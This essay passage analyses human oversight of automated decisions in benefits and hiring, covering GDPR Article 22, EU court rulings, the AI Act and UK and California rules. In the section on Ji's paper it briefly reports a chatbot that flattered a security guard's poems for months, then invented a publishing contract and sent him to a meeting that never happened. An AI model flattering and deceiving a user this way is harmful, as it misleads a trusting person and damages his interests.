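Better accuracy wouldn't fully solve this problem. Suppose a simulation correctly predicted that 62% of claimants would accept the new form. The agency would know how claimants would answer its question, but Ruth might have wanted to tell it that the form needs a different question, about help at work. In a consultation she could also hear other claimants' arguments, change her mind, and demand to know why the agency had ignored her. If she has a right to a say in how the agency treats her, correctly predicting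 what she would have said doesn't satisfy that right. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson quote Geddes' warning that once people's choices can be predicted at little expense, letting them decide for themselves "will feel increasingly costly".

Interviewing Ruth doesn't give the agency permission to speak for her either. Park and colleagues paid participants $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and experiments. They recommend collecting this much detail when researchers expect to use a simulation for many purposes. If Ruth gave the agency an interview on those terms, her simulation could keep answering questions about proposals she had never heard of, after her circumstances or opinions had changed.

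Defenders of simulation can fairly reply that real consultations are often poor. The people who respond tend to have time, confidence and a strong opinion, and Ruth may have none of these. If the agency would otherwise ask nobody, simulated claimants might at least draw its attention to people it had overlooked. Park and colleagues' results give this some support. When simulations were based on interviews and surveys, their accuracy varied between income groups no more than the consistency of those groups' own answers did, but this required interviewing people from all those groups first.

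A reasonable test of whether simulated claimants have replaced real ones is whether a real claimant's answer could still change the decision. If the agency uses simulated claimants to draft its form, then shows the draft to Ruth and others while it can still change it, the simulation has helped it consult them. The simulation has replaced Ruth if the agency finalises the form using the simulated answers and she first sees it when she has to fill it in.

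## What the law requires of human involvement

Once Ruth's agency has finalised a form without asking her, the law may be the only way left to make it consider her views. Much of that law depends on whether a person took part in the decision and what counts as taking part.

Karl, a hypothetical officer at another benefits agency, approves about 200 of its software's recommendations in a seven-hour day, which gives him about 2.1 minutes for each. He may open any file and overrule any recommendation, and last month he overruled three of 4,000. Whether the claimants he refused got a human decision depends on which law applies.

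### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An agency would be making such a decision if it sent an applicant a refusal that no officer had read.

The three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards. Ruth's formula also uses her diagnosis, and because the rules for health data are stricter,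 the agency would need either her explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

In guidelines adopted in 2018, the EU's data protection regulators rejected a literal reading of "solely", which would exempt any decision that a person signs. Under that reading, Karl's approval would remove both the ban and the right to human intervention, so a claimant could be better off if nobody had signed her letter. The regulators wrote that an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Karl has the authority to change the decision, but he can't consider much data in 2.1 minutes.

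In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a similar view in a case about drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for alleged fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the software's findings, but the court considered their role little more than symbolic. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to automated decisions of the kind Article 22 restricts.

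### When a score is the decision

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, first had the chance to interpret Article 22 in a case about credit scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who share their characteristics. SCHUFA told the woman her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions.

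If SCHUFA was right that it had decided nothing, the woman could not have obtained an explanation of her score from anyone. SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation, and the lender couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had reached the score. The CJEU's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber)* (2023) closed this gap by treating the score itself as the decision.

The EU Court of Justice held that "decision" is broad enough to include the calculation of a probability. Nobody at SCHUFA weighed the woman's case, so the calculation was solely automated. The score also affected her significantly, because lenders drew "strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was low. A bank employee could therefore no longer take the score outside Article 22 by signing the refusal, because the relevant decision,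 the calculation of the score, had already been made without human involvement.

The CJEU also described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so an organisation can break it even if the person affected never complains. It held that when a national law authorises automated decisions, that law's safeguards must include at least human intervention and a chance to contest the result. This helps people like Ruth, because a benefits agency would usually rely on a law rather than consent or a contract.

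It isn't certain that the ruling covers Karl. His agency produces the recommendations and also makes the final decisions, so a claimant knows whom to ask, and the gap that worried the judges is smaller. But the judges also wanted to stop organisations from avoiding Article 22 by calling a score mere preparation, and Karl's agency could do that too. According to Lölfing and Boardman in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, Hamburg's data protection regulator took the view that the ruling covers AI-based decisions generally.

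Karl followed the software in 3,997 of 4,000 cases, or 99.9%, which looks like drawing strongly on it. But agreement alone doesn't show whether he exercised his own judgement, so a court would need to know what he does when the file contradicts the software. The CJEU didn't have to decide whether SCHUFA's customers exercised judgement, because it took the German court's description as given. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left that court to establish whether the score had actually determined the refusal and whether any exception applied.

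### What counts as an explanation

When Article 22 applies, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The CJEU explained what this means in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor credit risk.

The court held that she was entitled to learn, in a concise and intelligible form, which procedure and principles the company had actually applied to her data. Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how much the result would have changed if her data had been different. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interests against hers.

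Ruth's agency could comply by telling her that she would have qualified with three hours of work a week, so she would know what to contest. Such an explanation would be less useful with a model that combines thousands of features. The agency might correctly tell her that two fewer clinic visits would have changed the result, without revealing that the model had no data about the sister.

If Karl's signed approval means Article 22 does not apply to a decision, the claimant may lose her right to this explanation as well as her right to human intervention.

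### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in the Digital Omnibus, a package intended to simplify EU digital law. The proposal dates from 19 November 2025, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. It would have dropped the wording about a right not to be subject to automated decisions and clarified that automation can be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made the same decision. For example, a bank's automated loan decisions could still count as necessary even if its staff were able to assess the loans.

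EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this moved Article 22 away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, also had doubts, and its first compromise draft appeared to remove the changes to Article 22's structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) called this a welcome development.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, reports that by May 2026 the Council's draft kept much of the Commission's rewrite but restored the "right not to be subject". The draft kept the point about contracts only in a recital, an explanatory passage that can guide judges but doesn't bind them. It also told the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates national regulators, to write guidelines on the criteria for these decisions. Barczentewicz, whose research centre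 had argued for much of the reform, complains that this returns the question to the regulators who had read the law too strictly. People who worry about rubber-stamping might welcome that, since regulators wrote the guidelines against fabricated involvement.

The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Negotiations with the European Parliament will begin once Parliament has its own position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. Until both agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

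### Oversight under the AI Act

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions made without human involvement, whereas Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. High-risk systems include those that assess whether someone qualifies for public benefits, and many used in hiring and credit.

The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 14 also requires the system to be provided in a form that helps its users stay aware of automation bias. A separate article requires organisations that use such a system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

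Karl's agency could do most of this without changing his working day. It could give him a course on automation bias, a clear screen and a button marked "overrule", and still leave him 2.1 minutes for each file. A claimant's lawyer could argue that nobody can oversee anything effectively at that speed, but Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no rate of errors that an overseer must catch. The trial with doctors in Pakistan suggests that training can't be relied on to make oversight effective either. The Act is much more specific about systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other biometric features. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

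The Act also covers fewer systems than Article 22, which covers any automated processing of personal data, however simple. The Act's definition of AI leaves out software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to Ruth's formula if officials wrote it by hand. Robodebt's income averaging would probably have been excluded for the same reason.

Agencies do not yet have to follow Article 14, even if their models are complex. It was due to apply to most high-risk uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed it. Barczentewicz gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefits and hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The EU adopted the amendment on 29 June, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, and it came into force in July.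 Agencies therefore have 16 more months to use such systems on claims before the oversight rules apply.

### Britain and California

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations may generally make significant decisions by software alone, provided they inform people and let them comment, get human intervention and contest the result. The old restrictions still apply to decisions that use sensitive information. They would protect Ruth, because her diagnosis is health data, but not someone whose claim depended only on income.

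The Act also provides an explicit test for "solely", whose meaning had been unclear. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test has to consider how far the decision was reached by profiling, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

The British regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, says in its *Guidance on AI and Data Protection*, which predates the Act, that reviewers should weigh and interpret a recommendation, consider other relevant factors, and have real influence over the result. If they routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. This puts the burden on Karl's agency to show that he judged the claims, rather than on a claimant to show that he didn't. Three overruled recommendations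 in 4,000 would be poor evidence unless he had also kept notes on the rest.

California has the most concrete test. Under privacy regulations that the state approved in September 2025, a person is involved in a business's decision only if he or she:

- knows how to interpret and use the software's output
- reviews and analyses that output and any other relevant information
- has the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

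These regulations cover businesses, not benefits agencies, so suppose Karl worked for a delivery company and some of his 200 recommendations were to dismiss a driver. He would meet the third condition and perhaps the first. He would fail the second whenever he approved a dismissal after looking only at the recommendation. A lawyer could show this from the company's records of which files he opened, without working out what he was thinking.

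In September 2026, California adopted a law aimed at firing decisions that AI makes alone. The strength of such a rule depends on what a person must do before a decision no longer counts as made by AI alone. If a click is enough, a company can comply by hiring someone to click, but if that person must look into the worker's conduct themselves, the company will need more managers or fewer dismissals.

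### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight of software used by governments. Some restrict decisions made without a person, some require that officials keep their discretion, and others call for meaningful oversight. All of them depend on people being able to spot and correct a system's mistakes, but Green argues that the research on reviewers mostly shows they can't.

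If he is right, the rules are harmful as well as ineffective. An agency might struggle to defend a system that is often wrong, or that decides something no formula should decide. Once the law requires an officer to check each result, the same system seems acceptable. When it goes wrong, the agency and the company that sold it can blame the officer. The Wisconsin court that ruled against Eric Loomis offered similar reassurance when it allowed judges to use the risk score provided they did not let it determine the sentence. A judge who means to give a score little weight may still give it a lot.

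Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show that the algorithm suits the decision and produce evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then review this justification and could reject it. Karl's agency would have to test whether officers who have 2.1 minutes per file catch wrong recommendations, perhaps by planting some. If they didn't, the agency would have to give them more time or do without the software.

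Defenders of oversight rules can argue that even a poorly followed rule gives people something to enforce. The Uber drivers could challenge their dismissals as automated because Article 22 restricts decisions made without human involvement. Without it, a symbolic review would have been legal. Green could answer that few people have the money or evidence to bring such a case. That is true, and it is a reason for regulators to check reviews without waiting for complaints.

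Green's evidence comes mostly from experiments on people who look through a stream of recommendations, as Karl does. Someone who reviews a decision after a complaint is in a different position, because the claimant has told him what to check and may have brought evidence that the software never had. Terry Carney was reviewing such cases when he ruled against Robodebt's averaging. Green's argument is therefore a serious problem for Article 14 and for human approval of every output, but a much smaller one for the right to contest a decision.

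Green's own remedy could also fail. He wants evidence and public scrutiny, which were missing when the Australian cabinet approved Robodebt on misleading advice, but the agency that wants the software would still prepare much of the evidence. Huq would also focus on testing the system, though he is more willing than Green to let a well-tested one decide.

### The standing of the person judged

All these tests concern what Karl knew, what he could change and how carefully he read. Ji (2026) argues in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that research on human oversight also tends to concentrate on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks it matters more whether the person being judged can understand the judgement, question it and reshape the decisions that the system organises.

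The paper is mainly about "opting", the philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit's term for knowingly making a decision that will change one's life and can't easily be undone. Ji fears that AI can weaken people's ability to choose while leaving them feeling that they are choosing. In one example, a chatbot praised a Chinese security guard's poems for months, then invented a publishing contract and sent him to a meeting that never happened. The refusal may affect how Ruth lives for years, though she isn't choosing a career, and Ji includes welfare agencies among the institutions whose use of AI determines which options people have.

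The three abilities are a useful test of the law. Since Dun & Bradstreet Austria, EU law has protected understanding fairly well on paper, at least where Article 22 applies. The AI Act will add a right to an explanation of the system's role in some high-risk decisions, including ones that a person formally makes. Article 22 and its British successor both protect questioning by letting people contest a decision that software makes alone. If Karl's review counts as meaningful, that right does not apply, and his claimants must rely on the ordinary right to appeal a benefits decision. A driver dismissed by a delivery company may have no comparable right of appeal.

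Reshaping is harder. Research on "recourse" looks at how to tell people what they could change to get a better result, and Ji objects that this usually begins after somebody else has fixed the goal. For example, telling Ruth to work three hours instead of six might get her the benefit next year, but she would have to give up work she can do with her sister's help, and the advice treats the agency's way of counting hours as settled. Ji also stresses that bad guidance most harms people with little money and few others to advise them. A claimant who can't afford to lose three hours' pay while she waits to reapply would gain nothing from the advice.

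Ji makes a theoretical argument and doesn't work out what reshaping would mean in a benefits office. A legislature sets the conditions for a benefit on everyone's behalf, and one claimant shouldn't be able to rewrite them for herself. But Ruth could have some influence without that power. Ji recommends that institutions keep lasting records of the assumptions behind a system's recommendations and give people chances to reopen decisions. If the agency had recorded its analysts' assumption that people do their hours unaided, Ruth could challenge it, and a tribunal's ruling could help later claimants who also rely on a sister's help.

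The GDPR contains one modest duty to consult the people affected. Before an organisation processes data in ways likely to put people's rights at high risk, it must assess the effects and, "where appropriate", seek the views of those people or their representatives. Ruth's agency could decide that asking claimants wasn't appropriate, and if it did ask, it would still be free to ignore what Ruth told it.
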